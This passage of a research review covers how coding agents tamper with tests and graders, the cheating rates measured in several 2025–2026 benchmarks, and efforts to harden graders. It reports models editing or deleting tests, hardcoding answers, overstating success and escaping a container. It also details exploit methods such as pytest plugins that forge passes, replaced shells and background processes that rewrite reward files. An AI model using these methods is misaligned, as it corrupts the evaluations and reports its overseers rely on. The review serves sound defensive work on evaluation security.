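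F measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read, p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests the agent has broken. B is 1 if the agent has broken any of those pass-to-pass tests and 0 otherwise. A step earns the change in Φ, and earlier steps receive a discounted part of that credit.

In the `is_adult` task, opening `ages.py` earns 0.05 and correcting the comparison earns 0.2. Making the function always return `False` would break `test_forty`, the only pass-to-pass test, and reduce the reward by 0.12. Undoing that change would restore the 0.12, so an agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the code. Rereading a file earns nothing.

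Measuring p and b requires a test run after every change. Cui and colleagues do this in a second container, which replays each change to the repository and runs the tests while the agent keeps working in the first. Over 9,600 rollouts, this added about two seconds of waiting on average. The second container still uses processor time and memory, but the result suggests that developers can avoid much of the delay from extra containers by running them in parallel.

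A separate container does not by itself stop test tampering, because it replays the agent's changes, which could include an edit to a test. If the grader restored the original tests before each run, the edit would leave p unchanged and earn nothing. If the grader ran the edited test, p would rise from 0 to 1, and the command that changed the assertion would earn 0.2, as much as a real repair. Training would then reinforce that command through its own reward as well as through the credit it shares with the rest of the rollout.

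## How often models tamper with tests they can edit

Training can reinforce the rewriting of test assertions only if the agent sometimes rewrites them. By 2025, finished models were reported to do similar things. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a finding by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, that OpenAI's o3 and other models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on its RE-Bench tasks. One method was to replace the function that reads the clock, which fooled the scoring program. A developer also complained that when tests failed, a coding assistant had "just casually deleted my test file".

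Such stories don't give a rate. Ordinary benchmark scores don't either, because they count a pass earned by cheating as a real one.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, so they counted any pass as cheating. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written description, and told agents to follow the description.

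The researchers changed the tests in two ways. In a one-off version of the `is_adult` task, `assert is_adult(18)` would become `assert not is_adult(18)`. A conflicting version would keep the original assertion and add its opposite, and no ordinary function can satisfy both. For SWE-bench, they kept a changed test only if both the human-written fix and an empty patch failed it.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. The prompt forbade changes to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, but it worked without tools there, so the kind of problem does not alone explain the gap.

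The models also cheated in different ways. Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks into four kinds:

- editing the tests
- writing special cases for the tested inputs
- recording earlier calls, so that the same input can give different results
- returning objects with a rigged definition of equality

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. In one Django task, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory assertions both passed. In the `is_adult` task, a function could count its calls and return `True` the first time it received 18 and `False` the second.

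### Hidden, read-only and editable tests

Most studies of cheating compare models. Zhong and colleagues also ran the same models on the same tasks and changed only the agent's access to the tests. That comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of letting an agent edit the tests.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on the impossible tasks | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
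| Read and edit | Frequent | The baseline |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for Opus 4.1 | About the same |
| Hidden | Almost none | Worse |

The grader enforced the read-only condition by undoing any changes to the test files before scoring. SWE-bench's grader does the same, so the condition tested that safeguard on agents with a strong reason to edit the tests. The safeguard helped most with Opus 4.1 because that model cheated mainly by editing tests. Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks. If it had lost every pass that involved edited tests and had not switched to another method, its pass rate would have fallen to about 10%.

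Restoring the files doesn't stop the other three methods, because they change the source code. Hiding the tests makes all four much harder, but it also removes information that helps an honest agent. The few remaining passes mostly came from solutions that agents had written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

Cheating also depended on the prompt and on whether agents could submit more than once. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt asked it to implement the description and not to modify the tests. Telling it to stop and report faulty tests lowered the rate to 1%. The prompt made much less difference on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with the looser prompt and 54% with the stricter one. Averaged over all the models, letting agents submit more than once raised honest passes on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating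 on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

The researchers then let agents end the attempt by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Sound tests beside the solution

An impossible task gives an agent an incentive to tamper with tests that most tasks lack. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all with sound tests. Each workspace held the problem statement, a solution template, test cases in `test_cases.json`, and a script, `test.py`, that ran them. The agent could edit all four files. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

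They ran the coding agents of three companies. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents tampered with the tests very rarely.

| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Wrote a heuristic that handles only some cases | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

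The other nine problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two, but none of the agents changed the test files. These nine problems, about 6% of the set, accounted for nine of the thirteen cases of hardcoding.

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect cheating. The simplest flags any change to the two test files. Of these three agents, it flagged only Gemini, whose solution was correct every time. The researchers suspect that Gemini deleted the files because it had learned in training to clean up its own test files. Detecting an edit to the tests therefore doesn't show that the agent's pass was undeserved.

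Held-out tests have the reverse weakness because they check only the submitted program, not how the agent behaved. They caught some hardcoding, but three of Claude's heuristics passed the visible and held-out tests. Some genuine attempts also failed because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Claude sometimes hardcoded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only passing programs would miss those attempts.

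The best method was to have a model read the final program. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no confirmed case. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers read only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged.

Cheating is harder for models to detect in a repository than in a single program. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as judges, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case, an agent that had to replace two outdated Django settings wrote a correct fix, then reversed it to pass a faulty test. The agent described the reversal as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted that explanation.

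### A way to report faulty tests

If faulty tests cause much of the cheating, an agent might cheat less when it can report them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested this on the nine faulty EvilGenie problems. In some runs, agents had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority. In some, they had a policy document that prohibited hardcoded answers and changes to test files. Eight models attempted each problem five times under every combination of these conditions, for 360 runs per combination.

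| Condition | Runs with any hacking | Hardcoded answers | Changed test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 runs | 35 runs |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 32 runs | 22 runs |
| Policy | 9.7% | 12 runs | 23 runs |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 runs | 15 runs |

Changes to test files occurred in about one run in ten without help and one in twenty-four with both measures. They fell less than hardcoding, which nearly disappeared. A single sentence in the prompt, without the tool or the document, lowered the overall rate only to 16.9%.

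Being able to file a report did not seem to make agents give up. Gomez checked the answers without relying on the faulty tests and found that agents solved 50.6% of the problems without the two measures and 52.5% with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in just over half of its runs, and those runs lasted longer than the others.

When models had both the tool and the policy, 19 runs still involved hacking, all of them from two Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

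The 23.6% baseline excludes six models that Gomez tested but left out of the main experiment because they hacked in fewer than 8% of their runs, so it is not an estimate for frontier models in general. The results also depend heavily on the choice of problems, with baseline rates on individual problems ranging from 2.5% to 77.5%. The models hardly ever hacked on nine problems with sound tests.

### Warnings against unknown shortcuts

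A policy can prohibit changes to test files only if its writer has thought of them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested how much a warning helps when it is less specific. They added an `admin/` directory containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal Bench tasks. File watchers recorded every access to these files, so counting accesses did not depend on a judge. The experiment measures whether agents read tests and solutions they should leave alone, but gives little evidence about whether they would edit them.

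| Model | No warning | General warning | Warned of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

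The general warning told agents that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that they should avoid it. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Naming the forbidden files almost eliminated the behaviour in those four, but a developer can only do that after finding the loophole. Even with the files named, one GLM-5.2 agent that had already run scripts from `admin/` reasoned that the prompt prohibited reading the files, not running them.

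The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in `admin/` explained what the files were for but did not tell agents to keep out. In one run, Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. The watchers counted that run the same as one in which Gemini copied the reference solution.

Agents opened the forbidden files more often on harder tasks, and half of the agents that opened them had done so within the first quarter of the run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar effect of difficulty in text-based games. It also found that once a model had read the hidden answer in one game of Wordle, it almost always did so again in later games played with the first still in memory.

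Seeing another agent cheat can have a similar effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents shared a record of their submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew they only had to pass the visible tests, 33% cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

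### Constructed tasks and real work

A reader could object that these experiments set up the conditions for cheating, and the cheating rates do depend heavily on the task. Roth and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 samples from the two older benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks from *ImpossibleBench* and on at most 2% of those from *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 cheated least on *ImpossibleBench* but read the planted files most often. A model's cheating rate therefore means very little without a description of the task.

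Measured rates are lower on tasks whose shortcuts are less artificial. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could skip a check, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with functions used for scoring. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the exploit in 72% of the cases Thaman found.

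*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe finding before deciding whether to keep it.

The category closest to test tampering was "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 95 of them, and in 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. In another 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously overstated its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the integration tests.

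The 1.9% includes agents that bypassed code review or switched off pre-commit checks, so it is not a rate of test tampering. It also leaves out milder cases. Under the judging instructions in the fuller version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a case was severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a project's main branch. An agent that loosened an assertion out of habit on a branch awaiting review would usually not qualify.

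Public complaints mention test tampering only occasionally. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user-reported incidents. A language model classified 45 of them as test tampering and 622 as destructive actions. Because these are counts of complaints, they depend on what users notice, and a user is more likely to notice a missing database than an assertion missing from a test.

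Real sessions therefore suggest that serious tampering is uncommon in everyday work. They are weaker evidence about training, where agents more often face tasks they cannot pass honestly. The nine faulty problems in EvilGenie were already in LiveCodeBench, and the original SWE-bench had faulty tests too. Training can also amplify tampering that starts out rare, as it did in the `run_tests()` experiment.

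### When an edited test is correct

Programmers change tests all the time, so counting every edit as cheating would exaggerate the problem. Transluce's judging instructions base the verdict on whether the changed test can still catch the faults it was meant to catch. Adding a required field missing from the test data counts as a repair, while deleting the assertion that failed counts as gaming.

Some of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* looks like repair by this standard. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed the bug, then found that the altered test expected two references to the same class to be different objects. The agent checked how Python behaves, reversed the assertion, and explained in its summary that the test had been wrong. *ImpossibleBench* counted this as cheating because the prompt had forbidden any change to the tests.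 The agent did disobey, but its code and the new assertion were both right. This was an unauthorised repair rather than test tampering, because it did not make failing work count as passing. GPT-5 did more harm with its object that equals any string, although it left the test files unchanged.

Protecting tests by restoring the original files makes it more important that the tests are correct, because restoring them also undoes justified edits. If a restored test is wrong, an agent that fixed both the code and the test scores 0, while an agent that broke the code to satisfy the test scores 1.

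### The newest models

The safety company Gray Swan launched the latest broad comparison, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker uses 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table adds figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

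| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But rates can differ just as much within one company, as they do among Google's three models.

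Gray Swan's idea of cheating is broader than test tampering. It includes interfering with scoring, undermining the purpose of a task, and overstepping a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A model that does well on such tasks could still edit tests, and one that does badly might never edit them.

Low scores may also reflect a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an environment with a planted shortcut, which Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered this to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

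Fable 5.2 also exploited a real flaw in a Terminal Bench task about making a program faster, by doing much of the work outside the part that the grader timed. These findings come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative, but they matter for Gray Swan's scores. Keeping benchmark tasks private stops developers from training on them, but a model may still notice that a task looks like a test. Its score would then underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere.

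### Evaluated behaviour and rewarded behaviour

These studies did not reward the evaluated models for cheating. The models' behaviour reflects all their earlier training, including the text they learned from, the graders used and any later attempt to remove unwanted behaviour. A model's tampering rate therefore does not prove whether its developer rewarded edited tests or had secure graders. The `run_tests()` experiment could connect training to behaviour because researchers trained the same model with and without the loophole, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model.

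Zhong and colleagues don't identify a cause, but they doubt that greater scale alone explains the cheating, because models from different companies cheat in such different ways. The graders used in training could produce such a difference. A grader that restores the test files before running them removes the reward for editing tests, but not for writing code that special-cases them. This fits the contrast between GPT-5, which often wrote special cases, and the Claude models, which mostly edited tests, though many other differences in training could also explain it.

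Developers can also change the reward an agent gets when it cannot finish a task honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI blamed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among other causes. Gomez reports that OpenAI proposed training with graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task and stopping, whereas an ordinary test-based reward gives it nothing.

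## Audits of the grader and attempts to put the tests out of reach, 2026

An agent that cannot edit the tests may still be able to change the settings that control them, the program that runs them or the log that records their results. In 2026, researchers began attacking graders themselves to find such weaknesses, without waiting for a model to cheat.

### Ten benchmarks attacked on purpose

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark produces its scores, looks for eight classes of flaw, then writes an attack and improves it until the score stops rising. The attack must run through the benchmark's official entry point and cannot alter the benchmark beforehand. It may use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

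| Class of flaw | What it means |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can contain instructions to a model that acts as judge |
| Weak string matching | An answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 matches any of them |
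| Gaps in the grading logic | A run with no test results counts as a pass |
| Reliance on untrusted output | The grader reads a log or reward file that the agent's code can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access it does not need |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its attacks passed about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. These figures measure what the graders accept, not how often a model would try the same thing.

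A coding agent then repaired each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked it again. The table shows the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass without solving them.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before repair | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repository repairs | 100% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder repository repairs | 100% | 23% |
| FrontierSWE | Very long programming tasks | 100% | 100% |
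| Terminal Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Websites | 100% | 6% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |

Nearly every repair stopped the original attack, but BenchJack usually found another. The number of exploitable tasks fell by more than half only in SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld, WebArena and AgentBench. Up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% in all four, and to zero in OSWorld and WebArena. Zero here means only that BenchJack found no further attack.

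Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the grader read data from a different process, user account or container than the agent's. Where the agent and the grader shared all three, each new safeguard was another file or program that the agent could change.

### Configuration files and plugins

SWE-bench's grader now restores the test files on its list after it applies the agent's patch. BenchJack's attack instead adds a configuration file at the top of the repository, and the file survives because it is not on that list.

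When pytest starts, it loads this file automatically. Programmers use files like it to add plugins, pieces of code that pytest runs at set points, such as after each test. The plugin in BenchJack's file changes every recorded result to a pass.

In the `is_adult` example, the agent would leave the faulty comparison in `ages.py`. The hidden test would run and fail, but the plugin would change the record, so the log would list the test as passed. Comparing the log with the exit code probably wouldn't reveal the change, because pytest counts its failures from the same records. A single nine-line file passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

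A fresh container does not help, because the added file is part of the patch, p. In the formula restore_F(s₀ + p) + t, the grader restores only the files in F, and the added file is not one of them.

The first repair rejected any patch that created or changed one of several files that Python or its test tools load automatically by name. BenchJack then put its code in an ordinary source file, which runs when the tests import the project. This code worked out the names of the hidden tests from the grading script, printed a passing line for each, and ended the process before any test ran. This method passed 400 of the 500 tasks. Most of the other 100 came from Django, which prints its test results in a different format.

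Banning files by name can also penalize honest agents. The list includes files where Python projects declare their dependencies, so the grader would reject a correct repair that updated one of them.

SWE-bench Pro received a more thorough repair. The new grader cut off the network, rejected any run in which a required test also appeared as failed, and moved the log parser out of the container. The number of exploitable tasks fell from 731 to 171, all in Python projects. In two of those projects, the attack added a configuration file to a subdirectory, because the grader cleaned up only the top level.

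Listing the files that may enter the grading container is safer than listing those that may not. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, give an example from a repair to Astropy, an astronomy library. They first moved the grading into a fresh container but copied in the whole project folder, so tests submitted by the agent could still replace the real ones. Their next version copied only the source file that needed the repair, and the grader supplied its own tests. This works if the task builder knows where every reasonable repair would go, but an agent that fixed the bug in a different file would lose its fix.

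### System programs, build products and processes

Other attacks replace a program that the grader uses. Terminal Bench's original grader downloads a test runner and then runs the tests in the agent's container. BenchJack replaced the download program with one that supplied a false runner. A repaired version of the grader printed secret random markers around the test output and ignored any text outside them. BenchJack then replaced the shell, which runs commands, with one that printed a false pass between the genuine markers. The repair failed because the agent still controlled the program that wrote the text between the markers.

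Grading in a fresh container removes this dependence, because the replaced program stays behind in the old one.

Compiled files left behind by the agent create another gap, because a compiled program can differ from its source code. If the grader runs one of these files, the reward can depend on behavior that isn't visible in the source. The grader can avoid this by discarding compiled files and rebuilding the program.

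Code run in one test can also change the compiled program used in another. A Terminal Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Grades the Agent?* that the task's tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment. The Python code can therefore replace the compiled program with one that only prints the expected answer. Running each test in a fresh environment prevents this.

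An agent can also start a background process that keeps running after its turn ends. If this process can write to the file that holds the reward, it can wait for the grader to write 0 and then change the 0 to 1. Grading in a fresh container leaves the old processes behind, but the agent's program can start new ones when the grader runs it.

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks and again after the grader finishes. It takes the grade from the grader's own output rather than from a file the agent could have modified. When it collects the agent's changes, it ignores the repository's Git configuration, which could hide an edit. For each attempt, it records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading began.

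### Logs and permissions

Stricter rules about the format of a test log make passes harder to forge but don't prevent forgery. SWE-bench's repaired parser, for example, accepted a passing line only if it contained a properly formed test name, so BenchJack generated such names. A more lasting repair is to ignore the program's report of its own success and check the values it computes.

Excessive permissions make other flaws worse. A program with administrator rights can read or replace almost any file in its container, including the expected outputs and the test runner. Running the agent and grader under separate user accounts reduces this risk, even when they share a container. According to Houlamy and colleagues, METR's Task Standard runs its scoring code in the agent's container under a different account. But the scoring code still relies on files and programs that the agent could have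 changed.

BenchJack's developers turned their findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. In it, they recommend submitting an empty answer to every task, since any score above zero reveals a fault in the grading logic. They also recommend considering, for each input the scoring code reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

### The Multi-step SWE grader

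*Multi-step SWE* combines most of these repairs. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, each with its own grader. After the agent finishes a step, the grading works roughly as follows:

1. The system copies the workspace into a separate container. Some tasks leave compiled files out of this copy.
2. The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code, using an account with few permissions.
3. It runs the program under the same account, which cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward file.
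4. It ends the agent's processes.
5. It computes the reward, which is zero if the build failed, a group of tests ran fewer cases than it declared, or grading took too long.

The developers attacked early versions of their own graders and added a check after each success.

| Program in the task | Attack | Result before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing server | A background process changes the reward file | Step passed | The score travels through a channel that the agent cannot write to |
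| Java project | A planted part of the test runner reports every test as passed | Step passed | The grader's own runner loads first |
| Go toolchain | The program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read them |
| Protocol Buffers compiler | The build unpacks a hidden copy of the official compiler | Step passed | The grader scans every file the agent can write, including inside compressed files |
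| Cryptography library | The program stores outputs and returns them for repeated inputs | 194 times faster, against 38 for the reference solution | The grader changes the inputs on every timed call |

Rebuilding from source did not stop the hidden compiler, because the agent's own build unpacked it. In the cryptography task, the program computed its answers correctly the first time and stored them. This made the repeated measurements meaningless without any interference with the grader.

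The developers tested each new check against the attack that prompted it and against the reference solutions. This shows that known attacks fail and at least one honest solution still passes, but it doesn't measure how often attacks that nobody thought of would succeed. Ghosh likewise requires scripted cheats to score 0, and also repeats runs to confirm that they give the same result, checks which parts of the environment the agent can access, and compares attempts by real models with the records of what they did.

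### How many attacks survive separation

Zeng and colleagues measured how much cheating remains possible when the tests are kept separate from the agent. They first audited 1,860 command-line tasks by asking three frontier models to cheat without seeing the grading code. They confirmed exploits in 409 tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0.

They then moved the grading of 102 Terminal Bench tasks into separate containers. To decide what to copy, they ran each task's reference solution and recorded which files it changed. They deliberately made the first list broad, and it usually included the whole working directory.

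The system then ran a loop of attacks and repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those used in the final test, read the grading code and tried to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeded, another agent proposed a repair to the grader, the agent's environment or the list of copied files. The system accepted a repair only if a review found that it had not weakened the task, known honest solutions still passed, and a new agent could still solve the task from its original instructions.

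The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each successful attack was really a cheat.

| Grader | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without the grading code | Attacks with the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate container after the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

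Separation alone more than halved the success rate of attackers that could not see the grading code, but it barely affected those that could. The repair loop helped against both, but when the models could read the code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 63% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40%.

The checks on each repair also mattered. In one comparison, an agent collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair without those checks. The repair lowered the success rate of Opus 5's attacks with the grading code to 72.5%, but it also cut the share of honest attempts that passed to 83.0%, and a grader that rejects correct work is a poor source of reward.

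Attackers that read the grading code are a severe case, but keeping the code secret offers less protection in training than in a single evaluation. A policy in training may attempt tasks with the same grader thousands of times, and reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit that the policy finds by chance.

### Why running the agent's code leaves a dependence

The check that holds the source code c fixed and varies everything else, z, can detect a fake test runner or a stray process left in the workspace. But the code can also change z during grading, for example by modifying the test runner when both run in the same process. A fresh container cannot prevent this, because the grader has to run the code that makes the change.

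Houlamy and colleagues tried to limit the damage with SplitBench, a system that separates running the tests from judging their results. For the `is_adult` task, a trusted program outside the container could hold the ages 17, 18 and 40 and the answers `False`, `True` and `True`. It would send only the ages into a fresh container that holds the agent's code. An adapter, a small program in that container, would run `is_adult` on each age and return the results, which the trusted program would compare with its answers.

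Printing "PASSED" does not help the agent in this arrangement. Its code can take over the adapter, but it still has to return the right values, and the expected answers never enter the container. The protection depends on how hard those values are to guess. A random guess would get all three `is_adult` answers right one time in eight, but a long string or a table of numbers would be much harder.

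The researchers used AI agents to convert tasks for SplitBench from Terminal Bench and from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that shares its name with Together AI's trained agent. The converting agents wrote 429 attacks that tampered with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but the researchers included a conversion only if it rejected all of its attacks.

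In a later, more demanding test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it, with access to all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 of them.

| Why the other 42 attempts passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 33 |
| The answers were already public | 5 |
| The program faked the required feature | 3 |
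| The conversion contained a mistake | 1 |

One weak test was meant to verify a count of the tokens in a dataset, but it checked only that the correct number appeared somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. In the case of the conversion mistake, a comment in the grading code contained the expected answer.

The three faked features show that grading still depends on the agent's code, because the trusted program receives the values that code returns but cannot check how it produced them. In one task, the agent was supposed to add rolling statistics to a data library, but its code passed the tests' calls to another library that already had the feature. In another, the agent's code wrote the adapter's report itself. It did not need the hidden answers, because the expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, could be worked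 out from the task description and the grading code.

SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Some tasks have thousands of these tests, and converting each one would take a lot of work, so in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks the grader accepts the test runner's report on regression tests. An agent could forge that report to hide damage to the rest of the project, but it would still have to return correct values for the new feature.

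All of these protections depend on the container confining the agent. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to act outside their container and gain administrator rights on the machine.

### Protected tests that reject correct code

Keeping tests out of the agent's reach helps only if the tests are correct. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) first looked for tests that accept incorrect patches. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 16 from R2E-Gym, a collection that several groups have used for reinforcement learning. At least one wrong patch passed the tests in 14 of the SWE-bench tasks and 4 of the R2E-Gym tasks. The samples are small, and all 14 SWE-bench cases came from Astropy or Django.

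Rajan also compared the scores of 134 published systems on SWE-bench tasks with weak tests and tasks with sound ones. The systems scored 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. This is consistent with weak tests inflating scores, but all 134 comparisons rely on the same 49 tasks. If the 14 tasks with weak tests were easier in some other way, every system would show the same gap.

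A language model then wrote additional tests for 11 tasks with poor graders, to catch the wrong patches. Rajan ran each test on the correct human fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. A protected grader that included any of these 65 tests would have given a score of 0 to an agent that submitted the human fix.

Some of the faults were simple. One test referred to a class by a name that did not exist in the test file. Another supplied the same argument to a function twice, which is an error in Python. Django's `escape()` function converts characters such as `<` into codes that are safe to show on a web page, but a third test checked that it converted the codes back into characters.

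Before running any of the tests on the human fix, Rajan had asked another language model to read and judge them. The model rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired by the new tests. Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the model had approved. Six failed on the correct fix, one worked as intended, and one could not run in its test file for technical reasons.

Discarding the tests that failed on the human fix left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired. Asking the model for replacements raised this to 9, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as one that asked for different ideas. The figure of 9 still depends on the judge's decisions about whether each surviving test would catch the wrong patch. Running the tests on that patch would have given more direct evidence.

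Checking generated tests against a single correct fix can also miss ones that reject other correct fixes. A generated test for `is_adult` might check that the source code contains `>=`. It would accept the human repair but reject `return not age < 18`, which is also correct.

In training, the faulty `escape()` test could reinforce a program that broke the function to pass it, if no other test detected the damage.

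### What a copy leaves behind

Clean-copy grading transfers files, and not every result is a file. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks they attempted. They excluded 14 because of SplitBench's design:

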